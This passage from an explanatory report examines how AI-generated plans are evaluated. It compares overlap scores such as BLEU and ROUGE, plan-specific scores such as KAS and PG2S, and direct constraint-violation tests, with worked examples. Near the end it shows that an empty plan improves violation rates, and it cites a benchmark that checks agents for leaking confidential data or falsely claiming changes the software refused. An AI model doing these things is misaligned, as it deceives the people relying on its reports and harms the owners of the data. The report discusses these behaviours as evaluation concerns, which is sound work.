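| Smallest PlaSma model, trained on several tasks | 14.47 | 2.85 |
| The same model with a verifier | 14.49 | 4.23 |
| Largest PlaSma model, trained on several tasks, with a verifier | 15.54 | 4.58 |
| CoCoGen | 18.07 | 4.55 |

When it saw no examples, Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, had the lowest BLEU score but the second-highest rating. The worst-rated system had nearly three times its BLEU score. Raters scored Davinci's plans higher than the human-written ones, which averaged 4.57. When Davinci was shown a few example plans, its BLEU score doubled but its rating rose by only 0.06 points, so the examples must mainly have changed how it worded and laid out its plans.

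BLEU does better in a narrower comparison. The team tested six of its models with and without a verifier, a second model that scores each candidate step for whether it makes sense at that point. The verifier raised both BLEU and overall quality in all six cases. Across these 12 versions, all trained on the same kind of plans, the correlation between the two measures is about 0.39. But the size of a BLEU gain was a poor guide to the size of the quality gain. The verifier added 0.02 to BLEU and 1.38 points to quality for the smallest model in the table, but 2.01 to BLEU and only 0.36 points to quality for the largest model trained on one task.

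The ratings also have limits, because raters read the plans without carrying them out. They could miss a precondition that becomes obvious only when someone tries to follow the plan. They would almost certainly notice more obvious errors, such as those in one small model's plan for brushing teeth, which repeats "Get toothbrush" six times before the last step.

Brahman and colleagues also tested their largest model in VirtualHome, the simulated household, on 88 tasks. They compared each generated program with a human-written one by the common-subsequence measure that Huang and colleagues had used on pairs of human programs:

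| System | Executability | Common subsequence | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with the method of Huang and colleagues | 77.17% | 19.10% | 18.33% |
| PlaSma | 76.38% | 28.36% | 41.38% |
| PlaSma with a verifier | 94.18% | 31.93% | 43.68% |

In this table, text overlap tracked correctness more closely than executability did. The first two systems' programs were almost equally executable, but people judged more than twice as many of PlaSma's programs correct, and PlaSma's common subsequence was also clearly longer. Adding the verifier raised executability by 18 percentage points, while correctness rose by two and the common subsequence by less than four.

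One likely reason is that every system used Huang and colleagues' translation into VirtualHome commands, which makes many steps executable whether or not they serve the goal. When a plan shares a sequence of actions with a human program, that is at least evidence that the model was attempting the right task. But three systems are too few to establish a rule, and PlaSma had an advantage on resemblance because it was trained on about 4,000 human-written plans from the same collection, while the GPT-3 system saw only a relevant example for each task. People also judged only 67% of the human programs correct, so even the reference programs were often doubtful.

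### Recipes with the wrong ingredients

Recipes make it possible to look at resources directly, because a program can list the ingredients that a recipe mentions and compare them with the ones available. Liu, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play Recipe Generation with Content Planning*, gave several systems a title and a list of ingredients and asked for the instructions. They compared 4,000 generated recipes with the originals and also counted ingredients that were not on the list, as a percentage of the number supplied:

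| System | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Unsupplied ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecipeGPT, random sampling | 11.5 | 34.8 | 24.0% |
| RecipeGPT, beam search | 12.2 | 37.1 | 21.9% |
| NeuroLogic | 11.8 | 38.2 | 22.5% |
| The team's system | 13.9 | 39.1 | 20.7% |
| The team's system, with the original's outline | 14.3 | 40.6 | 22.0% |

The overlap and correctness rankings partly agree. In eight of the ten possible pairs of the five systems, the system with the higher BLEU score also used fewer unsupplied ingredients. The same was true of ROUGE-L in seven pairs. The system with the worst overlap used the most unsupplied ingredients, but the one with the best overlap ranked only third at avoiding them.

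The system with the best overlap, in the last row of the table, was given the outline of the original recipe. The method normally predicts an outline of stages, such as mixing, cooking and cooling, and then writes a recipe to fit. Using the original outline brought the text closer to the original recipe, but the share of ingredients that hadn't been supplied rose from 20.7% to 22.0%.

The ingredient counts are rough because the program looked for exact strings and could miss plurals and synonyms. Liu and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare systems, and the figures span only 3.3 percentage points. The researchers also asked people whether a reader could make the dish from the recipe. In separate comparisons on 100 recipes, people rated the version with the original's outline slightly above the version without it. They rated NeuroLogic and RecipeGPT with beam search below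 the version without the outline. Ranking the systems by BLEU gives an order consistent with these ratings. On the evidence of this study, overlap was a better guide to whether a recipe was broadly usable than to whether it kept to the available ingredients.

Adding a resource to a list does not ensure that the plan uses it either. In *Assistive Recipe Editing through Critiquing* (Antognini, Faltings and colleagues, 2022), models rewrote recipes to include a requested ingredient. Even when the researchers added the ingredient to the list by hand, RecipeGPT mentioned it in only 33% of the instructions and BART in 41%. An evaluator who compared only the ingredient lists would have missed most of these failures.

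Dietary restrictions are a stricter test because they forbid particular resources. *Substance over Style* (Hegel, Rao and colleagues, 2020) tested 12 systems on rewriting recipes to meet seven restrictions, including vegan, nut-free and alcohol-free. For each of 1,000 recipes, the study used ROUGE-L recall to measure how much of the original recipe survived, and also measured the share of the new recipe's ingredients that obeyed the restriction.

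A simple rule-based program that swaps each forbidden ingredient for a standard substitute scored 98.76 on ROUGE-L, far above every other system. It ranked eighth for the share of ingredients that were allowed, at 96.1%. The system with the highest share, 99.9%, was a language model that rewrote each step without seeing the rest of the recipe, and it scored only 31.81 on ROUGE-L. Across all 12 systems, the rank correlation between the two measures, which compares only the order of the systems, is about 0.37.

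This study uses ROUGE differently, comparing each rewrite with the original recipe, which breaks the diet. An unchanged recipe would therefore score 100. Hegel and colleagues meant the score to show whether a rewrite was still recognisably the same dish, and they set aside the rule-based program's score as artificially high. That score is still a clear example of the outdated reference problem from the tea example, because the forbidden ingredient counts as a match.

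The obedience figures also make the recipes look safer than they are, because they count ingredients rather than recipes. A score of 96.1% means that 3.9% of ingredients were forbidden. If each ingredient independently had that chance of being forbidden, about 30% of recipes with nine ingredients, the median in this collection, would contain at least one forbidden ingredient. The true share could be lower if violations cluster in a few recipes.

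A recipe can stay close to the original text and still follow the rules. Three experienced cooks made 30 of the recipes vegetarian, and their versions scored 77.08 on ROUGE-L and 99.7% on adherence to the dietary rule, compared with 35.44 and 96.3% for the team's best model. The cooks changed only what had to change. The rule-based program also changed little, but it missed uncommon ingredients and did not adjust quantities, cooking times or techniques. Both careful and careless editing can therefore produce a high overlap score.

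### Program code and tests

A computer program is a plan for a machine, and tests show fairly reliably whether it works. *CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compares two generated programs with a reference program that sorts a list of numbers by comparing neighbours with the sign ">". The first is identical to the reference except that it has "=" in place of ">". It cannot run, but its BLEU score is 0.961. The second sorts correctly, but it uses different variable names and stops early when nothing is left to swap. Its BLEU score is 0.204.

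The researchers collected programs from several language models, ran each one on an average of more than 100 tests, and recorded the share it passed. The three collections had over 33,000, 3,000 and about 4,200 programs for testing. The rank correlation between BLEU and the share of tests passed was 0.12, 0.18 and 0.10, respectively. CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also compares the code's grammatical structure and the flow of data through it, had higher correlations of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.33. Running only the small sets of tests that originally came with the tasks gave correlations of 0.41, 0.68 and 0.70, so even an incomplete check was far more informative than comparing wording.

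Requiring an exact match did not help, although it did well in the code study that Oliva and colleagues cite. Exact match had a correlation with the tests below 0.05 in all three collections, because at most about one program in 900 matched its reference exactly. Almost every program therefore scored zero, so the measure could not rank them.

These correlations pool programs for many tasks, so differences between tasks could hide a useful signal within each one. In *VerilogEval*, Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem by looking at one task at a time. Their programs describe electronic circuits, and a simulator checks whether each circuit gives the right outputs. For two tasks, they plotted the BLEU scores of one model's correct and wrong programs. The scores overlapped so much that no pass mark would cleanly separate the correct programs from the wrong ones. Two tasks are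 a small sample, but earlier researchers had reported the same problem with code in other languages.

Overlap scores probably look worse on code than on everyday plans, because programmers choose their own variable names and one wrong character can stop a program from working. A person following a recipe can often work around a slip. Robot commands and laboratory protocols are closer to code in this respect, so the code results are a better guide to the risk of using overlap scores on them than the ratings of everyday plans are.

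### Traffic plans in 2026

Like the 2025 and 2026 robot studies in the first section, *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) still scores plans by overlap. Wisconsin requires transportation management plans for road works. They describe how to keep traffic moving and people safe during construction, with measures such as lane closures, detours and public announcements. Using 843 past plans, the team trained six open models to write the main sections from a project description, then tested them on a tenth of the plans, which it had held out from training.

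Training raised BLEU-4 from 14–19 to 46–51, and ROUGE-L from at most 10.5 to at least 54.5. Much of this gain came from learning the form and standard content of the documents. Without this training, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 10.5 to 45.7 on ROUGE-L when its instructions included three example plans from other projects, even though the examples contained nothing about the new road, its traffic or its detours.

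In the section on traffic incidents, an emergency response plan and coordination with emergency responders make up 95.3% of the entries engineers selected in the past. A program that always wrote these two entries would match most of the old plans without reading the project description.

Before training, one model scored 18.1 on BLEU-4 and 3.11 on ROUGE-2. Both scores depend on matching 2-grams, and BLEU-4 also depends on matching longer sequences, so it could hardly be six times as high if both counted the same words. The BLEU program probably counted something else, such as single characters or the marks that draw tables. Whatever the cause, these BLEU scores should not be compared with those from other studies.

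Sheng and colleagues added a second test because wording might not show whether a model had chosen the right measures. They extracted the traffic strategies from each generated plan and computed recall and precision against those in the historical plan. The models had reasonable recall but tended to add strategies the engineers had not selected. They also struggled with cost estimates and project-specific reasons.

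The second test found added strategies, a fault that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are badly suited to finding because the paper defines them by recall alone, which does not penalise additions. A list of strategies is also much closer to the decision a road agency has to make than a list of shared word sequences. But the test still uses the historical plan as the standard, even though an added strategy may be sensible and a matching one may have been a mistake in the original. Neither test would reveal that a proposed detour crosses a bridge too weak for lorries.

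### Ranking systems and judging single plans

Ranking whole systems and judging single plans are different tasks, so the results above do not contradict each other. The same distinction applied in the early tests of BLEU and ROUGE on translations and summaries.

A calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows how a score can be useful for ranking systems and nearly useless for judging single plans. Suppose that valid plans have an average BLEU score of 0.45 and invalid plans one of 0.40. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the groups overlap heavily. System A writes 80% valid plans and system B 20%. Their average scores are then:

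A: 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.44

B: 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.41

With 1,000 plans from each system, chance variation in the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 0.009. The true difference of 0.03 is more than three times as large, so A has the higher average more than 99.9% of the time. With 50 plans from each, A has the higher average only about 77% of the time.

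The same score is almost useless for judging single plans. A randomly chosen valid plan scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across all plans from both systems, the correlation between BLEU and validity is about 0.12, which is within the range Dong and colleagues measured for code. A score that ranks two very unequal systems correctly can therefore still be too weak to use for approving or rejecting individual plans.

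Even the ranking is reliable only if the two systems are equally familiar with the wording of the references, and often they aren't. Suppose system B was trained on plans by the same people who wrote the references, and this adds 0.05 to its score on every plan, valid or not. Its average rises to 0.46 and it overtakes A, although four out of five of its plans are still invalid. Testing more plans would only make the wrong ranking more certain, because averaging reduces chance variation but leaves a constant advantage in place.

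Something like this probably happened to Davinci, which wrote highly rated plans in its own style and came last on BLEU. The six comparisons with and without a verifier were fairer because both versions in each pair had learned from the same plans, and BLEU moved in the right direction in all six. Overlap is therefore most defensible for comparing versions of one system trained on the same data, over hundreds of test plans. Even then, a validator or human judge has to check a sample to find out whether a higher score means more valid plans.

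## Similarity scores made for plans, and a substitution test for any score

Robotics researchers have designed similarity scores for plans. These scores match actions and objects or compare meanings, instead of counting shared word sequences. They still compare the generated plan with a reference plan without executing the generated one, so they may miss a broken constraint.

### KAS: matching actions step by step

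Lin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Grounded Planning for Embodied Tasks with Language Models*, trained models to write plans for ALFRED, a collection of simulated household tasks with human-written instructions. They had two objections to BLEU and ROUGE. A plan earns credit for a sentence from the reference even if it puts the last step first, and "turn to the left" differs from "turn to the right" by only one word but sends the robot somewhere else. Their alternative, KeyActionScore (KAS), works like this:

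1. Pair step 1 of the generated plan with step 1 of the reference, step 2 with step 2, and so on. If the generated plan is too long, cut off the surplus steps. If it is too short, repeat its last step.
2. Extract the key action phrases from each step. A dictionary treats "turn left" and "turn to the left" as the same phrase, and "table" earns partial credit against "coffee table".
3. For each pair, calculate the share of the generated step's phrases that also occur in the reference step.
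4. Average these shares over all steps.

KAS does reflect whether a plan fits the room. Giving a small model a table of the objects present raised its KAS in unfamiliar rooms from 0.25 to 0.46.

The pairing rule can distort the score. If a sound plan starts with a harmless extra step, such as "wash your hands", every later step is paired with the wrong reference step and the score drops sharply. If a plan copies the reference and adds "stir in the cream" at the end, KAS cuts off the extra step and the plan scores 1. A broken tool in one step of a ten-step copy lowers the score by at most a tenth.

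Lin and colleagues acknowledged that they could not test whether plans with a higher KAS succeed more often. They tried using existing ALFRED robot programs to carry out the plans, but even correct step-by-step instructions made no obvious difference to the programs' performance.

### PG2S: matching steps by meaning

*Multi-agent Planning using Visual Language Models* (Brienza, Argenziano and colleagues, 2024) proposed the Planning Goal Semantic Score (PG2S), which also avoids execution. It argued that running a faulty plan can damage the surroundings and waste time, and that success rates are inconvenient to measure and often depend on paid human judges. *HELP* (2025), which describes a planner for household robots, adds that a perfect plan can fail because of the simulator's physics or the robot's controls. These are good reasons to check a plan before running it, but they don't favour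 similarity scores over other checks, such as a validator, which also works without moving a robot.

Brienza and colleagues also had two complaints about KAS. It relies on the reference being correct, but the ALFRED plan for putting hot bread in the refrigerator includes the step "put the knife in the microwave". It also penalises plans that depart from the reference's order, even when other orders may work. In their example, the reference plan is to put on both socks and then both shoes, while the generated plan is to put the sock and shoe on the right foot before starting on the left. This valid plan scores 0.33 under KAS and 0.83 under PG2S.

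Both halves of PG2S rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence, and texts used in similar ways get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

1. For the sentence half, a model called MPNet computes an embedding for every step. Each reference step is paired with the most similar generated step that is still unused. The pair counts as 1 if the similarity is above a threshold and 0 if not, and the half-score is the average over the reference steps.
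2. For the goal half, a grammar program reduces each step to its main verb, subject and direct object. Word2Vec, an older method for computing word embeddings, supplies the similarities of the verbs and nouns, with a threshold of 0.708. The pairing and averaging then work as before.
3. PG2S is the average of the two halves.

PG2S solves the problem of valid reordering by ignoring order. Shuffling the generated steps leaves the same pairs available, so, ties aside, a plan that puts on both shoes before the socks would also score 0.83. Extra steps don't lower the score either, because the average covers only the reference steps, so a copy of the soup recipe with "stir in the cream" added would keep a perfect score.

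PG2S doesn't solve the problem of wrong references. A plan still gets credit for repeating the reference's step with the knife and the microwave, and loses credit for sensibly leaving it out.

The threshold of 0.708 comes from *Uncertainty in Neural Network Word Embedding* (Rekabsaz, Lupu and Hanbury, 2016), which used it for a different purpose, improving document searches by adding related words. The paper set the threshold at the similarity above which an average word has 1.6 neighbours, because English words have 1.6 synonyms on average in the dictionary database WordNet. For embeddings of 300 numbers, this was 0.708.

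Finding "kettle" may well help a search for "saucepan", but a plan can't use a broken kettle in place of a saucepan. If the similarity of the two words is above the threshold, PG2S counts the broken kettle as a match. A higher threshold might exclude "kettle", but it might also exclude "pan", which would be a harmless substitute. No threshold can fix this, because the similarity of the two words is the same whether or not the kettle works.

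The goal half also discards much of the detail that constraints specify. The published rule reduces "heat the water in the kettle" to "heat" and "water", and it reduces "bake the chicken for 4 minutes" and "bake the chicken for 40 minutes" to the same pair. The tool and the baking time can then affect only the sentence half.

### Six altered plans

Brienza and colleagues tested PG2S by corrupting plans that their system had written and they had judged correct. In a plan for cooling a tomato, they replaced "kitchen" with "bathroom" and "tomato" with "bottle". The PG2S score fell from 50% to 25%, while the KAS score fell only from 30% to 26%. In a separate comparison of single steps, "walk to the moon" scored 0.67 against "walk to the desk" under KAS and 0 under PG2S. The grammar rule doesn't fully explain that zero, since "moon" and "desk" both follow a preposition and neither is a direct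 object.

The paper's results cover six plans:

| Words exchanged | PG2S before | PG2S after | KAS before | KAS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| laptop/bread, pen/knife | 0.458 | 0.138 | 0.211 | 0.148 |
| bathroom/kitchen, bottle/tomato | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.302 | 0.260 |
| monitor/statue, fire/lamp | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.311 | 0.208 |
| moon/desk, mouse/card | 0.875 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| pizza/coffee | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.055 |
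| card/pencil, restaurant/desk | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.102 | 0.036 |

The second row seems to be the tomato plan, although its PG2S figures differ from those in the paper's text. PG2S drops by at least half in every row.

Both scores fell in all six cases, so both ranked every plan above its own corrupted version. Using one pass mark for all tasks also requires comparing plans across tasks, and PG2S did this better than KAS. Of the 36 ways to pair an uncorrupted plan with a corrupted one, PG2S ranked 35 correctly and tied on one, while KAS ranked 26 correctly.

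This is evidence for PG2S, but it comes from only six plans, and the changes to them were crude. Most of the swapped words name unrelated things, whereas a kettle and a saucepan are similar. The corrupted plans also kept the generated plans' wording, so the test never compared a faulty plan that nearly copies the reference with a valid plan that is worded differently.

In that comparison, a ten-step reference with a broken tool in one step would probably outscore all six correct plans in the table. The other nine steps are unchanged, so its PG2S is at least 0.9 if identical steps always match, and none of the six correct plans scores that high.

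### Order, extra steps and impossible tasks

Pourasghari and colleagues, who collected the Persian instructions and photographs, revised PG2S in 2026 for their benchmark and called the new score PGOS-FA. It drops the thresholds and uses the similarities themselves, so a related but wrong tool always lowers the score. If the wrong noun has a similarity of 0.7 to the right one, one such error in a ten-step plan lowers the average similarity from 1 to 0.97.

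Each half of PGOS-FA now combines content and order. For a reference of m steps and a generated plan of n steps:

content = sum of the matched steps' similarities / the larger of m and n

order = 1 − reversed pairs / all pairs

half-score = 0.7 × content + 0.3 × order

Dividing by the larger length means extra steps now lower the score, but a harmless extra step lowers it as much as a forbidden one. The order term is a rescaled version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two orderings. *MMPlanner* (2025) uses tau to score the order of steps and gives the formula as 1 − 2 × (reversed pairs / all pairs), where a pair is reversed if its two steps come in the opposite order to the reference.

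For the sock example, the reference order is left sock, right sock, left shoe, right shoe. Suppose every step finds its proper partner with a similarity of 1:

| Generated order | Valid? | Reversed pairs | Order | Half-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right sock, right shoe, left sock, left shoe | yes | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| left sock, left shoe, right shoe, right sock | no | 2 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
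| left shoe, right shoe, left sock, right sock | no | 4 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The plan in the second row puts the right sock on over the right shoe, yet it scores higher than the valid plan. Tau counts all reversed pairs of steps equally, but the task only requires each sock to go on before the shoe for the same foot.

*Robobench* (2025), a test of planning for robots, handles this better. Annotators record only the required orderings, as a graph with an arrow from each action to those that must come after it. With two arrows, one per foot, the first plan passes and the other two fail. However, someone has to draw a graph for every task.

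Pourasghari and colleagues tested the order term on 233 reference plans. The plans scored 1.000 for order in their original form and averaged 0.531 when their steps were shuffled. The term clearly responds to shuffling, but the researchers counted every changed order as a violation, including any that would have worked. At a weight of 0.3, shuffling would lower the total score by only about 0.14 on average, so a shuffled plan with perfect content would still score about 0.86. By comparison, the team's planning system averaged 0.678 on 95 test tasks when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the plans.

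In another test, eight correct plans averaged 0.883 and eight incorrect ones averaged 0.595. Without the order term, the gap was wider, with averages of 0.876 and 0.513. Most of the incorrect plans had the wrong content rather than the wrong order, so this was not a fair test of the order term. The test does show that an incorrect plan can still score well above 0.5.

PGOS-FA also tracked human ratings fairly well. Across 79 generated plans, its correlation with the average rating from three people was 0.68. However, the raters judged how well each plan agreed with the reference, so the result supports PGOS-FA as a measure of resemblance to the reference but does not show whether high-scoring plans would work.

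The most useful addition for checking constraints is a rule for impossible tasks. If the reference marks a task as infeasible, an output that also labels it infeasible scores 1, and any plan scores 0. Refusing a feasible task also scores 0. This rule tests whether the model correctly decides if a task is feasible, instead of comparing wording, but it helps only when the whole task is impossible. If a plan for a feasible task uses a forbidden ingredient, similarity still determines its score. Only five of the 99 test instructions are infeasible, so a planner that never refuses loses at most about 0.05 from its average.

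### BERTScore and other comparisons of meaning

General-purpose scores based on meaning are easier to apply because they need no list of actions. The best known is BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed to treat paraphrases more fairly than overlap scores do. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

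BERTScore gives each word an embedding that depends on the words around it. It pairs each word of the generated text with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. To get recall, it pairs each word of the reference with the most similar generated word and averages again. It then combines precision and recall into F1, as ROUGE does.

Raw BERTScores usually fall in a narrow range and can look impressively high. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them by (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. *X-Planner*, the robot-planning paper that warns against reading BERTScore as task success, reports raw scores between 0.885 and 0.911 for four models. If b were 0.83, these would become 0.32 and 0.48. The ranking would stay the same, but readers would be less likely to take the lowest score to mean "88% right".

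*X-Planner* also reports robot trials, but for only one of the four models, so the two sets of results can't show whether a higher BERTScore goes with better performance on a robot.

Comparing meanings makes a score fairer to paraphrases but can make it less sensitive to a changed object. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) had small models guess the instruction behind each of four responses, then picked the best response by comparing the guesses with the real instruction. Counting shared words led to the right choice 37.4% of the time, BERTScore 36.1%, and a single embedding per instruction 27.7%, while choosing at random would give 25%. They suggest one possible explanation is that embeddings treat "New York City" and "Los Angeles" as close, although swapping one for the other would ruin a travel plan.

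Negation causes a similar problem. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differ by two words have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Inserting "not" into one of them produces a sentence with a similarity of 0.98 to the original, so the contradiction scores higher than the near-paraphrase. *Sentence Smith* (2025), which makes controlled edits to sentences, also found that embedding models handle negation and antonyms poorly.

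Models differ in this respect. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negated sentences with harmlessly altered ones. FastText, an older model, scored the negated sentences as closer to the originals. A version of MPNet, the kind of model PG2S uses, scored the harmless versions only slightly closer on one dataset. Anyone using such a score should therefore test it on their own plans first.

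### A substitution test

The following test shows whether a similarity score can detect violations. It needs no robot or simulator, only some plans whose validity is certain.

1. **Choose valid reference plans.** Take about 50 tasks and check each reference against the current constraints.
2. **Corrupt each reference with one change at a time.** Make one version with an unavailable resource, one with a wrong quantity, one with two steps swapped and one with a step missing. Confirm that each change really makes the plan invalid, because baking for 45 minutes instead of 40 may be harmless. For scores such as PG2S that ignore additions, also make a version with a forbidden extra step.
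3. **Collect valid rewordings.** Ask people who have not seen the reference to write plans for the same task, and check that these plans are valid. Include some that use other available tools or another valid order. Replacing a few words with synonyms would make the test too easy.
4. **Score everything against the original reference,** with the same program and settings.
5. **Pair each corrupted plan with each valid rewording of the same task.** Count the share of pairs in which the valid plan scores higher, with a tie counting as half.

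The comparison in step 5 matters most, because a more common one can be misleading. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a score's sensitivity as the share of degraded texts that score lower than their own originals. They pair it with stability, which is 1 minus the average change in score after a harmless edit. Both are useful, but BLEU can reach a sensitivity of 100% on corrupted references even if it cannot detect violations. An exact copy of the reference scores 1, so any edit that breaks even one n-gram match lowers the score. On the tea task, BLEU-4 ranks the reference above its copy with the broken kettle, but it also ranks that copy above the valid plan B.

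Ryan and colleagues also count reordering as a harmless edit. Reordering may be harmless in a product description, but a reordered plan needs checking before it can count as valid.

When a test uses several kinds of corruption, its result doesn't depend entirely on one that the score can't detect. Deviyani and Diaz (2025) point out in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* that ROUGE-1 doesn't change when words swap places, so a test made up only of swaps would give it an accuracy of zero. They also found that the accuracy of translation scores changed with the system that wrote the translations. A result from household tasks may therefore not hold for laboratory protocols, or even for household plans from another model.

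The numbers below are invented to show how to report the test. There are 50 tasks, each with one corruption of each kind and two valid rewordings, which gives 100 pairs per kind:

| Corruption | Score X: pairs ranked correctly | Score Y: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable resource | 12 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Wrong quantity | 9 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Swapped steps | 21 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
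| Missing step | 30 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| All | 72 of 400 (18%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

Score X is unsuitable for detecting violations because corrupted plans outscore valid rewordings in 82% of pairs. It might still score each of the 200 corrupted plans below its original, so a report should state which comparison it used.

Score Y gets 80% overall, but it does worse than guessing on swapped steps. An evaluator could use it to help find plans that use a wrong tool, but would need to check the order of steps separately. It also ranks 4 in 100 wrong-tool pairs the wrong way round, so it can't replace a check of which tools are available.

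Each task supplies eight of the 400 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty by drawing 50 tasks at random from the 50, allowing repeats, recalculating the percentages, and doing this a thousand times or more. The range of the middle 95% of the results shows how much the percentages depend on the choice of tasks.

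## Counting constraint violations

An evaluator can also check a plan directly against the constraints of the task. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the constraints from the task, not from the reference plan.
2. Write each constraint as a test with a yes-or-no answer.
3. Extract the resources and quantities that the plan uses.
4. Run every test on every plan.
5. Report the results separately for each kind of constraint.

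### From a request to a list of tests

A reference plan is a poor source of constraints because it mixes requirements with choices. The tea reference uses a saucepan, but a second pot would work just as well. A reference written before the kettle broke would not show that the kettle is unusable. The list of constraints should come from the request, the starting situation (including whatever is broken or missing) and standing rules such as food-safety law.

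A reference plan can still show that the constraints don't contradict each other. For *TravelPlanner*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 20 graduate students write a plan for each of 1,225 trip requests, and accepted a plan only if it passed every test. They used these plans to confirm that each request had a solution and to set its budget, not to score the wording of generated plans.

Many constraints never appear in the request because people take them for granted. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 800 trip-planning tasks, tests for unstated needs with a fixed table of facilities needed by 13 kinds of traveller, such as elderly or disabled people. To pass, a plan's best booking of each type in each city must offer at least one of the facilities listed for that kind of traveller. GPT-5.6, the strongest of 15 models, failed this test on 53.7% of the tasks where it applied.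 Its next most common fault, same-day journeys that left too little travel time, affected 13.3%. Checking only what the travellers had asked for would have missed the most common fault. Such a table is still a guess, and some travellers won't need the facilities it lists.

Other constraints, such as "keep the trip relaxed", are too vague to test until someone defines them, for example as at most two attractions a day. The evaluator also has to decide which tests apply to each task before seeing any plans. If a test of hotel rules applied only to plans that name a hotel, a plan without one would not be checked against those rules. In TREK, the task alone determines which tests apply, so they are the same for every model.

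### Tests for availability, budget and order

The availability test compares the resources that the plan uses with those that the task supplies. Subtracting the second set from the first should leave the empty set, ∅:

used − supplied = ∅

In the tea task, the supplied resources are the saucepan, stove, water and cup. The broken kettle is in the kitchen, but it isn't on the list because nobody can use it. Plan A puts the kettle on the stove, so removing the supplied resources from those it uses leaves {kettle}, and the plan fails. Plan B leaves nothing and passes. BLEU-4 gave Plan A 0.80 and Plan B 0.

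A forbidden resource, such as cream when a guest has a milk allergy, passes the availability test if it is in the fridge. A second test therefore requires that the plan and the forbidden list have nothing in common:

used ∩ forbidden = ∅

For that guest, the forbidden list must include butter and cheese as well as cream.

Extracting the resources is often harder than comparing them. A program that searches for the word "kettle" would wrongly flag a plan that says "do not use the kettle". It would also miss a resource that the plan needs but doesn't name, such as a heat source for "boil the water". A language model handles such cases better but still makes mistakes, so someone should check a sample of its extractions by hand. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to extract the hotels, meals and journeys from each plan before a program ran the tests.

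Asking the planner for a fixed format makes extraction easier, but planners don't always produce it. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) found in *State-Centric Decision Process* that 12–18% of the outputs from three common planning methods were malformed. An evaluator should count these as unusable. Otherwise a plan could pass simply because the program found no resources in it.

The budget test multiplies each quantity by its price and adds up the results:

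sum of (quantity × price) ≤ budget

Suppose the host with ten euros plans to buy two cartons of oat cream at €2.40 each and two loaves of bread at €2.90 each. Every item is affordable on its own, but the total is €10.60, so the plan fails. The prices should come from the shop's list, since those in the plan may be wrong. The quantities must also be right. TREK gives hotel prices per night for a room that sleeps two, so five travellers need three rooms. At €100 a room, three nights cost €900, but a program that counted only one room would calculate €300 and might approve the plan.

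The order test uses a list of pairs in which one step must come before another. For each pair (a, b):

position of a < position of b

For tea, one required pair is waiting for the water to boil and then pouring it. In the harmful swap, pouring is step 4 and waiting is step 5, so the plan fails the order test because 5 is not less than 4. The harmless swap, turning on the stove before putting the saucepan on it, breaks no required pair and passes. BLEU-4 gave both plans 0.87. A plan that pours the water but never waits for it to boil should also fail. The order test covers only the listed pairs, and checking every precondition requires a simulation.

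### Rates per plan and per constraint

"Constraint-violation rate" can mean two things, depending on what the evaluator divides by:

rate per plan = plans with at least one violation / all plans

rate per constraint = violated constraints / all constraints that apply, added up over all plans

Suppose four plans with three constraints each have 0, 1, 2 and 0 violations. Two of the four plans have a violation, so the rate per plan is 50%. Three of the 12 constraints are violated, so the rate per constraint is 25%. The rate per plan usually matters more to someone who has to use the plans, because a plan with one violation may be as useless as a plan with two.

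The rate per constraint is easy to lower by accident. Suppose the evaluator adds two tests that all four plans pass, such as "the plan is in English". The plans are the same, but the rate per constraint falls to 3/20, or 15%, while the rate per plan stays at 50%. Splitting one constraint into several has a similar effect if most plans satisfy the parts.

The rate per plan has the opposite weakness, because it rises with the number of constraints. If a planner has an independent 10% chance of violating each constraint, 27% of its plans will have at least one violation with three constraints, and 65% with ten. In *WorldTravel* (2026), a test of trip planning, more than 40% of GPT-5.2's plans were feasible on tasks with up to nine constraints, but only 13.5% were on tasks with ten or eleven. Two planners' rates are therefore comparable only if both planners were given the same tasks and their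 plans were checked with the same list of tests.

### Plans that break no rules because they do nothing

Now add a fifth plan to the four above, and leave it empty. It uses no resources, costs nothing and has no steps in the wrong order, so it passes all three tests:

| | Four plans | With the empty plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with a violation | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Violated constraints | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
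| Valid plans, if both violation-free plans reach the goal | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Both violation rates improve, although the planner has done no more useful work. Only the success rate gets worse, as it should.

Real systems can benefit from the same effect. In October 2026, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, gave 19 models ordinary office requests, such as replying to a customer, in simulated business software. They ran each of 41 tasks three times and checked for violations such as leaking confidential data or claiming to have made a change that the software had refused. Two of the models had almost the same violation rate:

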